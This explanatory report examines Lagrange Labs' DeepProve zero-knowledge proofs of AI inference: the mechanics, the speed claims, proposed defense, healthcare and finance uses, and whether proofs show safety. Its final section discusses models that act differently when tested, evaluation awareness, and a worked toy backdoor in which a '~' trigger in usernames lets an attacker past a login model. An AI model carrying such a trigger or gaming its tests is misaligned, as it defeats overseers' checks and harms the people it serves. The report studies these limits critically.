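# Lagrange Labs' case for verifiable inference as a tool for AI accountability and safety

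## What does a DeepProve proof establish?

DeepProve is software that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular AI model turned a particular input into a particular output. Lagrange Labs, a New York company, launched it in March 2025 and made its code public in June 2026. It belongs to zkML (zero-knowledge machine learning), a field that applies certain cryptographic proofs to neural network computations. Lagrange promotes DeepProve for defense, healthcare and finance, and as a safeguard for AI systems far more capable than today's.

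Such proofs are needed because most people use large models on a provider's machines and can't tell from the text they get back which model wrote it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a provider that advertises a model with 70 billion parameters and quietly serves an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. *NANOZK*, a 2026 paper on another proof system, adds that a provider could store the model's numbers less precisely to save money, or send back a cached response. Customers could check by running the model themselves, but they often lack the hardware, and if the model is proprietary, they also lack its weights, the learned numbers that define it. Researchers use the term "verifiable inference" for any method that lets an outsider check that a stated model produced a stated output. Inference means running a trained model on an input.

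Lagrange has a commercial interest in the answer. Clients pay fees in proportion to the computing that a proof requires (Lagrange, 2025), and a network of outside operators can do the work. The operators receive LA, a crypto token that Lagrange issued, whatever currency the client pays in. The network also creates new tokens equal to 4% of the supply each year, so that clients pay only part of what a proof costs. The crypto exchange Binance summarizes the design as "proof demand = token demand" in a 2025 profile of the token.

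### The statement

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Here the prover is whoever runs the model. The proof has to be sound, meaning a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. The zero-knowledge property lets a provider keep its weights secret and still be held accountable for the model's outputs.

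Secret weights raise a difficulty of their own, because the prover could make up a convenient set for each question. To rule this out, the provider first publishes a model commitment, a short value C that it computes from the weights. Nobody can feasibly find a second set of weights that fits the same C, and C does not reveal the weights. A DeepProve proof then establishes the following:

> The prover knows weights that match commitment C, and the model with those weights, given input x, outputs y.

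Whether y is true, or whether the model is any good, does not enter into it.

The input can in principle stay secret too, though Lagrange's wording is loose. Lagrange lists the model's input and output among the things the verifier uses, then writes that verification never reveals the input, but a verifier who has the input x has already seen it. To hide x, the prover would have to give the verifier a commitment to x instead, and the proven statement would then be about whatever input the prover committed to.

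For a language model, y is a whole passage. The model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and feeds each one back in before generating the next. According to *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), if a prover encodes that loop directly, either the proof's workload grows with the square of the text's length or the prover has to model computer memory inside the proof, which takes a lot of computation. DeepProve certifies the finished text instead. Given a complete passage, a language model computes its next-token prediction at every position in one pass, so the proof only needs to check that each token in the answer matches the model's prediction for that place.

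### From model file to proof

Lagrange's introduction divides the work into three stages. The first, preprocessing, happens once for each model. The developer exports the trained model to ONNX, a standard file format, and supplies some sample inputs. DeepProve reads the network's structure from the file and uses the samples to work out how to convert the model's values to whole numbers of limited size (quantization). It also generates the keys that the prover and verifier need.

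DeepProve generates a separate proof for each inference. It runs the quantized model on the input and records every node's inputs and outputs in an execution trace. It then proves that each node's step is correct and combines the pieces into a single proof. Different machines can work on different pieces at the same time, which allows the network of outside operators to share the work.

The verifier then takes the proof, the input, the output, the commitment C and the verification key, and accepts or rejects the proof. It never runs the model or holds the weights.

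### Checking a sum without adding it up

Most of the computation in a neural network is linear. Each output of a linear layer is a sum of products, each a weight times an input, and a large layer involves millions of these products. DeepProve uses the sum-check protocol for these steps, which lets a verifier confirm a very large sum with very little arithmetic.

For example, the prover claims that the values of f(a,b) = 2a + 3b + ab sum to 11 when a and b are each either 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 2, 3 and 6. The exchange runs as follows.

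1. The prover sums over b only, leaves a open as a variable X, and sends the result, 5X + 3.
2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 3 and 8, and checks that 3 + 8 = 11. It then picks a random number, say 4, where 5X + 3 equals 23.
3. The prover now has to show that f(4,0) and f(4,1) sum to 23. It sends f with a fixed at 4, which is 8 + 7Y.
4. The verifier checks that 8 + 15 = 23 and picks another random number, say 5, where 8 + 7Y equals 43. It works out f(4,5) for itself, gets 8 + 15 + 20 = 43, and accepts.

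Suppose the prover had claimed 12. The honest 5X + 3 would fail immediately, so the prover might send 6X + 3, since 3 + 9 = 12. At X = 4 this equals 27, but the true value is 23, so the prover now has to defend a second false claim. It could send 8 + 11Y, since 8 + 19 = 27. At Y = 5 this equals 63, but f(4,5) is 43, so the verifier rejects. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false claim passes a round only if the verifier happens to pick the crossing point. Real systems choose from a range so large that this practically never happens. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes a prototype, built on DeepProve's code, with roughly 2^254 numbers to choose from.

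Checking a sum of four terms this way is no easier than adding them, but each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a million terms takes only twenty rounds. At the end, the verifier needs only the function's value at a random point, but in a real layer that value depends on the secret weights. The prover therefore supplies the value, along with a short proof that it agrees with the commitment C. DeepProve links these checks through the network, turning a claim about one layer's output into a claim about the layer before it.

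Messages such as 5X + 3 reveal some information about f, so a proof that must keep the weights secret also needs random masking.

Some steps in a network are not sums of products. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Here DeepProve uses a lookup argument. Both sides agree on a table of every allowed pair of input and output, such as (−1, 0) and (2, 2), and the prover shows that every pair in the execution trace appears in the table. DeepProve's method, LogUp, turns this into a comparison of two sums of fractions. Let the number p stand for the pair (−1, 0) and q for (2, 2), and say the trace contains the first pair once and the second twice. The prover has to show that

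1/(X − p) + 1/(X − q) + 1/(X − q) = 1/(X − p) + 2/(X − q)

where the left side runs through the trace and the right side runs through the table, with a count for each entry. If the prover had slipped the false pair (−1, 1) into the trace, the left side would contain a fraction that no table entry could match, and the two sides would almost certainly differ at a random X. Tables have to be finite, which is one reason for quantization: a 12-bit number has only 4,096 possible values.

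A proof that anyone can check later has no live verifier to pick the random numbers, so the prover computes them by hashing everything it has sent so far. This technique is called the Fiat-Shamir transformation.

### Measured speed

In a paper accepted for the 2026 CCS security conference, Gailly and colleagues report proving about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, and 86 for Gemma 3, a family of open models that Google released in 2025. Verification took 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the proving over several machines raised throughput to 1,855 tokens a minute. Several of the paper's authors work at Lagrange, including its founder and chief executive, Ismael Hishon-Rezaizadeh, and others are at universities.

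The front page of Lagrange's *DeepProve* code repository lists lower figures for one server with 24 CPU cores and no GPUs, processing 512-token sequences.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens proved per minute, paper | 174 | 86 |
| Tokens proved per minute, repository | 67 | 27 |
| Time to prove 512 tokens, repository | 7.6 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Time to verify, repository | 1.3 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
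| Proof size, repository | 10.7 MiB | 27 MiB |

The paper's rates are about three times the repository's, possibly because of different hardware or a different version of the code. The repository's numbers are the safer guide for someone with one ordinary server.

Tokens per minute also makes short answers look faster to prove than they are, because much of the proving time comes from the weights and hardly depends on the length of the text. Lim and Yong timed pieces of GPT-2 on a laptop and found that going from 16 tokens to 256 only tripled the proving time of an attention block, from 3.35 to 10.05 seconds, and roughly doubled that of a feed-forward block, from 3.94 to 7.79. A ten-token reply would therefore take much more than a fiftieth of the 7.6 minutes in the table. Larger models also take longer. With their modified copy of DeepProve, Lim and Yong needed 1,256 seconds, about 21 minutes,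 to prove every part of a run of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on a context of just eight tokens. Verification took 17.7 seconds.

Lagrange uses the same unit to claim proofs up to 60 times faster than the earlier state of the art. Its comparison is with *zkGPT*, which proves a GPT-2 inference in under 25 seconds. Lagrange converts this to about 0.05 tokens a second, or three a minute, and DeepProve's 174 tokens a minute is 58 times that. But Gailly and colleagues themselves describe zkGPT as handling a single token, so part of DeepProve's advantage comes from spreading the computation for the weights over a long text. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) puts zkGPT's proofs at about 101 KB, roughly a hundredth the size of DeepProve's for 512 tokens. DeepProve's clear advantage is that it can prove complete answers.

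### The advertised speedups

Lagrange's best-known speedup figures predate its work on language models and come from much smaller networks. SourcePulse's *deep-prove* entry summarizes an earlier version of the repository's front page, which claimed that DeepProve generated proofs faster than EZKL, a widely used zkML tool that works on different principles. The claimed speedup was 158 times for an image-recognition network with 264,000 parameters and 54 times for a simple dense network with 4 million. Noda's *Verifiable On-Chain AI with zkML and Cryptographic Proofs* gives the underlying times. DeepProve took 1.24 seconds for the image network and 2.3 seconds for the dense one, while EZKL took 196 and 126.8 seconds.

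The 671x figure, which is for verification of a simple dense network, very probably compares DeepProve with EZKL. Noda describes both this figure and the 521x figure for the image network as comparisons with running the model again. That cannot be right, because DeepProve verified the image network's proof in about 0.6 seconds, and 521 times that is a little over five minutes. No computer needs five minutes to run a network of that size, but Noda reports that verifying EZKL's proof took that long.

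Lagrange measures the 1,000x figure only against "the baseline" and names no model or competitor. Its documentation page, *DeepProve*, changes this to "leading competitors".

EZKL was an easy system to beat. *Bionetta* (Zakharov, Kurbatov and colleagues, 2025) compared several proof systems on one machine. On three small image networks, EZKL took between 535 and 2,650 seconds to produce a proof, while zkCNN, an academic system from 2021, took between 1 and 4. The team was promoting a rival product, but it had no obvious stake in how EZKL compared with zkCNN. zkCNN is several years older than DeepProve, yet it was some 400 to 600 times faster than EZKL on these networks, though it could not handle the two larger ones in the test. It uses the same kind of layer-by-layer sum-check as DeepProve, and two of its three authors, Tianyi Liu and Yupeng Zhang, also co-wrote the DeepProve paper. EZKL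 verified its proofs for the small networks in 2 to 10 seconds in the same test, so the five-minute EZKL time behind Lagrange's verification multiples looks unusually slow.

None of this makes the original measurements false, but the problem is that Lagrange repeats them when describing its language-model work. In its announcement of the Gemma 3 work, Lagrange writes that the system "maintains" its 158x advantage, and in the press release for the open-source launch, Lagrange (2026) puts 671x in the same sentence as its language-model results. Lagrange also promises verification "in milliseconds" in that release. Its own figures for language models range from 1 to 4.3 seconds, and even the small image network took 0.6 seconds. A few seconds is short compared with the minutes that proving takes, and would be fast enough for most audits. The delay matters more when software has to check a proof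 before it acts.

### Conditions on the guarantee

A valid proof applies to the quantized model, whose values have been rounded to whole numbers. Developers normally train and run language models with floating-point numbers, which can represent fractions, so the rounding changes the results somewhat. For GPT-2 at 12 bits, Lagrange reports at least 99.6% cosine similarity to the floating-point version. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. But the customer sees the token with the highest score, and a slight shift in the scores can change which token that is.

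Lim and Yong counted how often that happens for TinyLlama, using their own adjusted quantization. The two versions of the model picked the same next token at about 85% of 334,705 positions in a standard collection of text. The differences add up over a passage, and for 16 short prompts the versions produced the same eight-token continuation only 31% of the time. The quantized model was not much worse at predicting text, and the result may not carry over to GPT-2 or Gemma 3. But it shows that a provider cannot count on answering customers with the ordinary model on fast hardware and proving the answers with the quantized one afterwards, because the proof fails where the two disagree. A customer who wants proofs therefore has to accept the quantized model's answers.

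The proof also assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its top-scoring token. Many chat services instead pick randomly from the most likely tokens to make the text more varied. A proof that covers this would have to show that the provider used random numbers fixed in advance.

The commitment C "binds particular weights, not a marketing name", as Lim and Yong put it. A provider can commit to the 8-billion-parameter model, label it the 70-billion one and still pass every check. If the weights are public, an outsider can quantize them the same way, recompute the commitment and compare. If they are secret, the customer needs a trusted party that has seen the weights and vouches for C. The trusted party's record would have to cover more than the weights, because the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), the rule for choosing tokens and the version of the proof software all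 affect the output. Without such a record, a customer still learns that the same weights answered today and yesterday. Secret weights also allow subtler cheating, such as the 2026 Hollow-LLM attack cited by Lim and Yong, in which a prover commits to weights that satisfy the model's equations but take almost no computing to run.

Finally, both the protocol and the code have to be sound. Lim and Yong note that the proof system might accept a false statement, or the equations it checks might not capture the model exactly. They found an open question about the equations in the code they worked with. Its checks on normalization, a step that rescales the numbers between layers, accept any result within an error bound, and nobody has shown that every result within the bound leads to the same tokens. The commitment scheme in their version also relies on public parameters that someone must generate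 from a secret, and anyone who keeps that secret could forge proofs. Their tests used parameters generated on the spot, which is fine for timing but not for real use. The protocol also assumes that the Fiat-Shamir step is secure. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed in 2025 that this step can let a prover get false results accepted for certain specially built computations.

An independent security audit would address some of these points. A web search for an audit of DeepProve found none, and the repository's front page does not mention one. Reviewers examined the paper before CCS accepted it, but that is not a line-by-line check of the software. Lagrange points to more than 12 million proofs generated in production. This is good evidence that the software runs reliably and that honest proofs pass, but very weak evidence about soundness, which depends on whether someone who knows the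 system well can prove something false.

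## What has Lagrange claimed and shown in defense, healthcare and finance?

Lagrange has published one worked demonstration in these three sectors, an autonomous reconnaissance pipeline announced in November 2025. It built the pipeline with software tools from the defense company Anduril. Its other defense announcements concern partner programs and supplier lists. Lagrange has only described possible uses in healthcare and finance, and in its press releases and documentation it names no hospital or bank that uses DeepProve.

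### The Anduril demonstration

Anduril builds drones and other autonomous military systems, and its Lattice software combines their sensor data and sends them instructions. The Lattice SDK is a kit for outside developers who want to write programs that work with Lattice. Lagrange Labs' *Lagrange Demonstrates Verifiable AI Autonomy in Anduril Lattice SDK Environment* describes a pipeline with these steps:

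1. A model assesses each incoming track (an object that the sensors are following) and decides whether it needs immediate action.
2. The system chooses a response based on the threat level and the distance. It can evade, intercept or keep the object under surveillance.
3. The system turns that choice into a bearing, a speed and a position.
4. DeepProve generates a proof for each of these decisions.

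The proofs show that the approved models, given certain inputs, returned "high threat", then "evade", then a heading of, say, 240 degrees. If someone had swapped in a different model, the proof would fail. This is useful for a system that an enemy may try to break into, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) likewise includes attackers who tamper with a model's output among the threats that such proofs address. But the protection covers the whole chain only if the "high threat" that leaves the first model is the same value that enters the second. A prover can ensure this by using one commitment to that value in both proofs. Lagrange does not say whether the demonstration did so.

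Lagrange presents the integration as the answer to three problems. One, which it calls the oversight gap, is that autonomous systems act faster than commanders can review their decisions, and a decision has already had its effects by the time anyone audits it. DeepProve provides a record of what the system did, when, and on what data, though the "when" needs a separate trusted timestamp because the proven statement contains no time. The record would help an investigator, but it also comes after the decision, so it gives the commander no more time to step in.

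The technology is better suited to the secrecy problem. A military wants to hide how its systems decide, while an oversight body needs evidence that those systems work as approved. Someone with clearance can examine the model once and record its commitment. Inspectors without clearance can then check that the same model made each decision, but not that the decision was sensible. Lagrange writes that overseers need to verify that the system "isn't malfunctioning", but if an approved model mistakes an airliner for a missile and orders an interception, the proof will still be valid.

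The remaining problem is speed. Lagrange writes that its proof "generates alongside the decision, not hours later in a lab", but gives no proving times, model sizes or hardware. The claim is believable for small networks. DeepProve generated a proof for a small image network in 1.24 seconds, and a model that sorts tracks by speed and distance could be much smaller. Proving takes minutes for the language models that Lagrange mentions at the end of the same release. The release repeats two general speedup figures, "158x faster verification" and "1000x performance advantages", but both are older than the demonstration, and the 158x figure originally described proof generation rather than verification.

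Lagrange also doesn't say whether the vehicle waits for a valid proof before it moves. Waiting adds the proving time to the vehicle's reaction time, but if it doesn't wait, a failed proof comes too late to prevent the move.

Lagrange calls this the "first production demonstration" of its kind, and its chief executive, Hishon-Rezaizadeh, says "We're demonstrating real systems, not research papers." The release mentions no aircraft, military unit or field exercise, and it quotes nobody from Anduril. Developers can build on Anduril's SDK without Anduril buying or testing the result. The demonstration is reasonable evidence that DeepProve can work with a Lattice program, but it shows very little about how DeepProve would perform on a vehicle with limited power and a poor radio link.

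### Oracle, Lockheed Martin and the partner list

In the same month, Lagrange Labs announced that it had joined the Oracle Partner Network, a program for companies that build on Oracle's products. It plans to offer DeepProve on the parts of Oracle's cloud that serve governments and defense agencies, but it names no agency that has signed up.

Lagrange Labs has announced that it is now an approved supplier in Lockheed Martin's vendor system. This makes it easier for Lockheed to place an order but is not itself an order. Lagrange names no contract or program, although Hishon-Rezaizadeh speaks of having "DeepProve in Lockheed's supply chain". A trade-press entry, Defense and Munitions' *Lagrange Labs*, reports a similar registration with Raytheon, which makes the Patriot missile defense system.

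Lagrange proposes to Lockheed that members of alliances such as NATO use proofs of inference to share intelligence. If one country's model found a missile launcher in a satellite image, the country could send its allies the coordinates and a proof while keeping the image and the model secret. The allies would learn that a model matching the sender's commitment produced those coordinates from some image. They would still have to take the sender's word that the image was recent and genuine, and that the model was good at finding launchers. Lagrange promises them "mathematical certainty" that the underlying data was unaltered, but a proof of inference cannot provide that by itself.

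By June 2026, Lagrange Labs (2026) was listing Anduril, IBM, Qualcomm, Lockheed Martin, Oracle, Intel, NVIDIA and AWS as partners it was "working with". Some of these relationships are fairly loose. They include the Oracle membership, the Lockheed registration and, as crypto.news' *ZK ‘redefines trust,’ Lagrange CEO says after NVIDIA Inception nod* reports, membership of NVIDIA's Inception program for startups. Lagrange has also changed how it describes itself. In September 2025 it said it ran a proof network for "AI, rollups, and cross-chain applications", the last two of which are blockchain uses. Two months later it described itself as a supplier of verification for "defense and national security AI systems", and by June 2026 it said it was building infrastructure "for AI and crypto".

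That June release also announced that the code was open source, which may matter more to a defense ministry or a hospital than any of the partnerships. A prover normally needs the model's weights and the input to make a proof, so sending the work to Lagrange's network of outside operators would give them the secrets the proof is supposed to protect. With the full prover and verifier available, an organization can inspect the software and run it on its own machines.

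The release includes working examples for GPT-2, Gemma 3, image models and simple classifiers, and describes Llama-class models as "in active development". In all three of its November 2025 defense releases, Lagrange had already listed Llama among the models it could prove.

### Diagnoses and patient data

In its May 2025 introduction to DeepProve, Lagrange asks readers to "imagine a world" in which hospitals validate AI diagnostic results without leaking patient data. Its documentation page, *Welcome to Lagrange*, makes a stronger claim, listing "Verify medical diagnoses and treatment recommendations" as an application.

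Whether patient data stays private depends on who runs the model. In one common arrangement, a hospital sends a scan to a vendor, which runs its own model and returns a result. With a DeepProve proof, the hospital could verify that the vendor used the model it had committed to, without seeing the model's weights. But the vendor, as the prover, still has to see the patient's scan.

The privacy claim works better if the hospital runs the model itself. The hospital could then commit to the scan and prove to an insurer or regulator that a particular approved model returned "suspected tumor", without showing them the image. But it would need a copy of the weights, which a vendor that keeps its model secret may not want to supply.

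Hiding the scan from the vendor as well would require the vendor to compute on encrypted data. In the July 2025 profile on Binance, Lagrange lists "private inferences", with encrypted inputs and outputs, among the capabilities it is still developing. Computing on encrypted data is a different technique from proving an ordinary inference and usually adds a great deal of computation of its own.

None of these arrangements shows that the diagnosis is correct. If the model overlooks a tumor, the hospital still gets a valid proof that the model returned "no tumor" for that scan. To find out how often this happens, somebody has to compare the model's answers with what the patients turned out to have. A proof could then help the hospital check that doctors are still using the version researchers tested, since vendors update their software.

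### A rejected loan application

Lagrange's finance claims range from modest to very ambitious. In *Lagrange Announces World's First Zero-Knowledge Proof of Google's Gemma3 Model*, Lagrange says financial institutions can give customers "cryptographic receipts" for AI decisions, which is a fair description of a proof. In the May 2025 introduction, it goes further and imagines credit decisions "proven to be made fairly".

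Suppose a bank publishes a commitment to version 7 of its credit model. The model scores applicants by taking half their yearly income in thousands of euros, subtracting their debts in thousands, and subtracting another 10 if they live in one of several listed postcodes. It rejects anyone with a score below zero. An applicant earns €40,000, owes €15,000 and lives in a listed postcode, so the score is 20 − 15 − 10 = −5, and the bank turns the applicant down.

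The bank gives an auditor a proof. If the weights are secret, the auditor learns that version 7 received an income of 40, debts of 15 and that postcode, and returned a rejection. This rules out some kinds of misconduct, such as rejecting the applicant on a clerk's whim and blaming the model, or using an unapproved version. But the auditor does not learn that the same person would have scored +5 and got the loan a few streets away. If the postcodes track ethnicity, the model may be discriminating unlawfully even though all its proofs are valid.

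Fairness usually involves comparing how a model treats different people, so a proof about one applicant isn't enough to test it. The auditor could invent pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode and ask the bank to run version 7 on each, with proofs. The scores of −5 and +5 would expose the penalty, as would one rejection and one approval if the bank returned only decisions. The proofs would stop the bank from secretly using a model without the penalty for the test, but the evidence about fairness would still come from the auditor's choice of applicants. Lagrange seems to recognize that proving a model's output is different from proving fairness, since the Binance profile lists "proofs of fairness" as a separate future product.

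The proof also has to cover the final decision. If the model produces a score and a loan officer decides what to do with it, the proof covers only the score.

### False inputs and missing records

The auditor in this example knows that the model received an income of 40, but not whether the applicant really earns €40,000. A clerk may have typed the wrong figure, or the bank may have changed it to get the result it wanted. The Anduril pipeline has the same gap, although Lagrange writes that each model ran on "verified data". DeepProve can show which data the model used, but something else has to verify that the data is accurate.

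This is why the Oracle announcement lists sensor provenance separately. Lagrange Labs wants to prove where data from satellites and other sensors came from, and that nobody altered it along the way. One way to do this is to put a secret key inside the camera or radar and have the device sign each reading. The proof of inference must then also show that the model's input is the signed reading. Lagrange does not explain how its version works or report a test of it.

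Signatures solve only part of the problem. A camera will correctly sign a picture of an inflatable decoy tank, and a hospital scanner will sign an image that a technician has filed under the wrong patient. The loan example involves no sensor, though an employer or tax office could sign a statement of the applicant's income.

A collection of valid proofs can also be incomplete. If a bank makes 1,000 credit decisions and hands over 990 proofs, all 990 can pass, and nothing in them reveals the other ten. The bank could run an application several times with slightly different figures and keep only the proof it likes. A proof is a file that its owner can delete, although Lagrange writes that DeepProve "creates an immutable record".

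Numbering the records, or including in each one a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the record before it, makes a deletion from the middle of the log visible. Neither method catches a decision that was never logged. For that, the auditor needs a count from another source, such as the number of rejection letters the bank sent. A stricter option is to require a proof before the system acts, so that the bank's system won't issue a letter, or a drone's controls won't accept a command, without one. A bank could easily tolerate the delay, but even a second or two might be too long for a drone trying to evade a missile.

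The third item in the Oracle announcement, "workflow integrity", is supposed to cover whole sequences of steps. Lagrange promises "end-to-end proofs" of these workflows but doesn't say how it would detect a step taken outside them.

### The production record

Lagrange supports its claims with large totals.

| Announcement | Proofs generated | Inferences verified | Setting, in Lagrange's words |
|---|---|---|---|
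| Gemma 3, September 2025 | over 11 million | 3 million | "production" |
| Lockheed Martin, November 2025 | over 11 million | not given | "production defense environments" |
| Open-source release, June 2026 | over 12 million | over 3 million | "production" |

The Lockheed announcement describes Lagrange's 11 million proofs as defense-related, which is hard to believe. Lagrange had already reported 11 million proofs in September, before any of the November defense announcements, without linking them to defense. The Oracle and Anduril releases give the same total and don't describe the proofs as defense-related.

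Much of the documented activity comes from Turing Roulette, a game in which players chatted with a stranger and guessed whether it was a human or an AI. Lagrange Labs says the game had more than 500,000 participants and 3.7 million inferences, each cryptographically verified. The Binance profile dates the game to the first quarter of 2025 and lists "over 3.75M proofs". Lagrange does not say how the game's inference count relates to its overall total of "more than 3 million" inferences, or how many proofs one inference takes.

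Nor is it clear what the game's proofs were about. Lagrange dates its first proof of a full language model to August 2025, and the Binance profile, with the game's total already in it, is from July. So the proofs can't have covered a chatbot's complete replies, and presumably they covered some smaller model. (Lagrange also writes in June 2026 that DeepProve has been in production for twelve months since that August proof, which is about ten months.)

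Players also had a financial reason to take part. According to Unchained, a crypto news outlet, playing the game was one of the main requirements for receiving LA tokens in the first free distribution, for which Lagrange had set aside 10% of the supply. The game is decent evidence that DeepProve can handle many small proofs for the general public, but not much evidence that a bank or a defense ministry would pay for them.

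### Compliance with regulators

In the June 2026 release, Lagrange Labs cites the EU's AI Act as a reason for urgency, because the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were then due to start on August 2, 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27 and moved the duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to credit scoring, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so it does not support Lagrange's case in defense, the sector where the company has announced the most.

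Of the Act's duties, DeepProve fits record-keeping best. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and a proof attached to each entry would show that the logged model produced the logged output. But the Act doesn't require cryptographic proof, and a company can comply with ordinary logs. Proofs might also help with the cybersecurity duty, since they would reveal if an intruder had replaced the model.

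A proof of inference can't show compliance with the duties on data governance, human oversight and accuracy, so a lender with a proof for every decision could still breach all three. The data governance rules cover the data that developers use to train and test a model, including whether it is representative and free of harmful bias. Human oversight requires that people can understand the system's output, overrule it and stop the system. To assess accuracy, the developer has to compare outputs with the truth.

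Lagrange also claims an "ongoing compliance engagement" with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the role of cryptographic verification in AI. The SEC's *crypto task force meetings*, a log that runs to March 16, 2026, lists only one meeting with Lagrange, on September 12, 2025, among well over a hundred with other companies and groups. The two may have been in contact in other ways or after the log ends.

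Lagrange's account of the meeting, in Bloomingbit's *Lagrange meets with U.S. SEC crypto asset TF*, is mostly about supervising digital assets. The company proposed a "sandbox", a trial under the regulator's supervision, in which DeepProve would help check that investors qualify for certain investments and simplify audits of brokers. It also suggested feeding proof data into the SEC's AI systems for enforcement. The account does not mention any SEC response.

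## Does proving an inference show that a model is safe?

A proof of inference does not show that a model is safe, because an unsafe model can also produce answers with valid proofs. Proofs can support safety in a narrower way, by showing that the model a company serves is the one that independent testers examined, though Lagrange claims much more than this.

### Lagrange's argument

On Lagrange's documentation page for DeepProve, the case runs roughly as follows.

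1. As AI approaches superintelligence, it may behave one way in safety tests and another way in use, help people create dangerous pathogens, or pursue its own objectives.
2. AI is a black box. People see its outputs but cannot verify the logic behind them, and "You cannot trust what you cannot verify."
3. Zero-knowledge proofs let anyone verify that a system used the expected model and computed its results accurately.
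4. Proofs therefore help keep AI safe and aligned with human interests.

Lagrange Labs lists "Understand and verify AI logic" and "Prevent harmful or deceptive AI behavior" among DeepProve's benefits. The company calls DeepProve "humanity's safeguard against deceptive or misaligned AI systems" on the welcome page of its documentation. A misaligned system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

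Hishon-Rezaizadeh has also discussed the idea on the crypto podcast Epicenter. The show notes for the episode *Lagrange* suggest that alignment "could be solved through cryptographic verification", although that is the podcast's wording and may not be his. The notes for a later interview, *Solving The AI Black Box*, describe the narrower aim of using proofs to ensure that lethal military decisions come from "the correct models under verified inputs".

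The worry about deception is reasonable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one language model, reports significant rates of "evaluation awareness", which means that the model recognizes that someone is testing it. The model does not always mention this in its written reasoning. A model would need this ability to deliberately behave better in tests, although recognizing a test is not the same as deceiving the testers.

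Lagrange uses "verify" in two senses. It means finding out why a model made a decision when Lagrange calls AI a black box, but only checking that the arithmetic followed the model's equations when Lagrange describes zkML. Google publishes the weights of Gemma 3, so anyone with a suitable computer can run it and check every multiplication, but they still won't know why it recommends one medicine over another. A proof saves the verifier the work of running the model again, so it can't reveal more than running it again would.

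Zero-knowledge proofs deliberately hide a model's weights, which researchers need to study its reasoning from the inside. Even access to the weights may not be enough. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) points out that people cannot read a matrix of weights the way they read source code.

### A model with a trigger

Suppose a company uses a small model to screen logins. The model computes

score = s − 100 × ReLU(k − 2)

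where s is positive for suspicious logins and negative for ordinary ones, and k is the number of "~" signs in the username. ReLU, as before, replaces negative numbers with zero. The company blocks any login with a score above zero.

An attacker's login has s = 40. If the username contains no "~", the score is 40 − 100 × 0 = 40, and the company blocks the login. If it contains three, the score is 40 − 100 × 1 = −60, and the attacker gets in. Testers could try thousands of ordinary usernames without noticing anything wrong.

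DeepProve could prove both results because the pairs (−2, 0) and (1, 1) belong in the ReLU lookup table, the rest of the arithmetic is right, and the weights match the commitment. The second proof would show that the committed model returned −60 for s = 40 and k = 3.

In a language model, the trigger could be a phrase, a date or any sign that testing is over. Someone might have planted it, or the model might have picked it up in training. Either way, the same weights produce both the good and the bad behavior, so checking that the weights haven't changed doesn't help. Yet Lagrange itself describes this danger when it warns of "distinct strategies" for tests and deployment.

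Dahlem and Vieira note that benchmark scores don't measure behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. They also cite research showing that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect from the weights. Their system uses zero-knowledge proofs to rule out one kind of hidden channel in add-ons to open models, but they call the result "not behavioral safety".

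The login proof would still help hold the vendor accountable after the break-in. The vendor could not claim that an intruder had swapped the model, because the proof shows that the vendor's own committed model let the attacker in.

### What "correct" means

A proof of inference also doesn't detect problems in the training data. If a company trains a hiring model on past decisions that favored men, the model may learn the same preference, and the proof covers only computation done with the finished weights. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) work on a way to check inferences with less computation, and they write that they deal only with "an already correctly trained model".

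As with the overlooked tumor, a false answer can have a valid proof. If a small language model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the provider can prove that the model produced that answer. If the provider corrected the answer to Canberra, it could no longer produce a valid proof, because Canberra was not the model's top-scoring choice.

Calling an answer "correct" can mean that the model computed it properly, that it is true, or that it was acceptable to give. An answer can be correct in one of these senses and not in another.

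| What happens | Properly computed | True | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model names Sydney as the capital | Yes | No | Harmless here |
| The provider secretly changes this to Canberra | No | Yes | Debatable |
| A model gives a stranger working instructions for making nerve gas | Yes | Yes | No |
| The login model lets the attacker in | Yes | No | No |

A DeepProve proof covers only the "properly computed" column, but Lagrange often doesn't distinguish between the three columns. Its May 2025 introduction accurately describes a proof as showing that "the output Y came from running the model on input X". But it also says that people must be able to verify "the correctness of its answers", and offers DeepProve as the solution. When Lagrange announced its Gemma 3 proof, Hishon-Rezaizadeh said that AI correctness is now "cryptographically guaranteed", according to Shapefin. This is fair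 if he meant the computation, but readers could easily think he meant that the answers are true.

In its documentation, Lagrange accurately defines zkML as proof of the "Correct Model" and the "Correct Computation", which in a sense states the limits of its proofs. But it never adds there that a deceptive model would pass both checks, and further down the same page it promises to prevent deception.

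Other writers have criticized this kind of overstatement across the field. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, complain that reference pages from the crypto companies Ledger and CoinGecko suggest that proofs confirm a model's size. *zkML Inference Proof*, a trade blog post by AI x Crypto Systems, calls such proofs "easy to oversell" and warns that they cannot show that the training data was clean or that an answer is true.

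Lagrange could reply that proofs don't have to replace safety tests to be valuable. They could make the tests count for more.

### Linking the tested model to the served one

Safety testers examine one version of a model. If the developer later retrains it, compresses it to save money or replaces it, the results may no longer apply, and customers usually have no way to tell. Proofs could solve this problem in three steps.

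1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model before testing starts.
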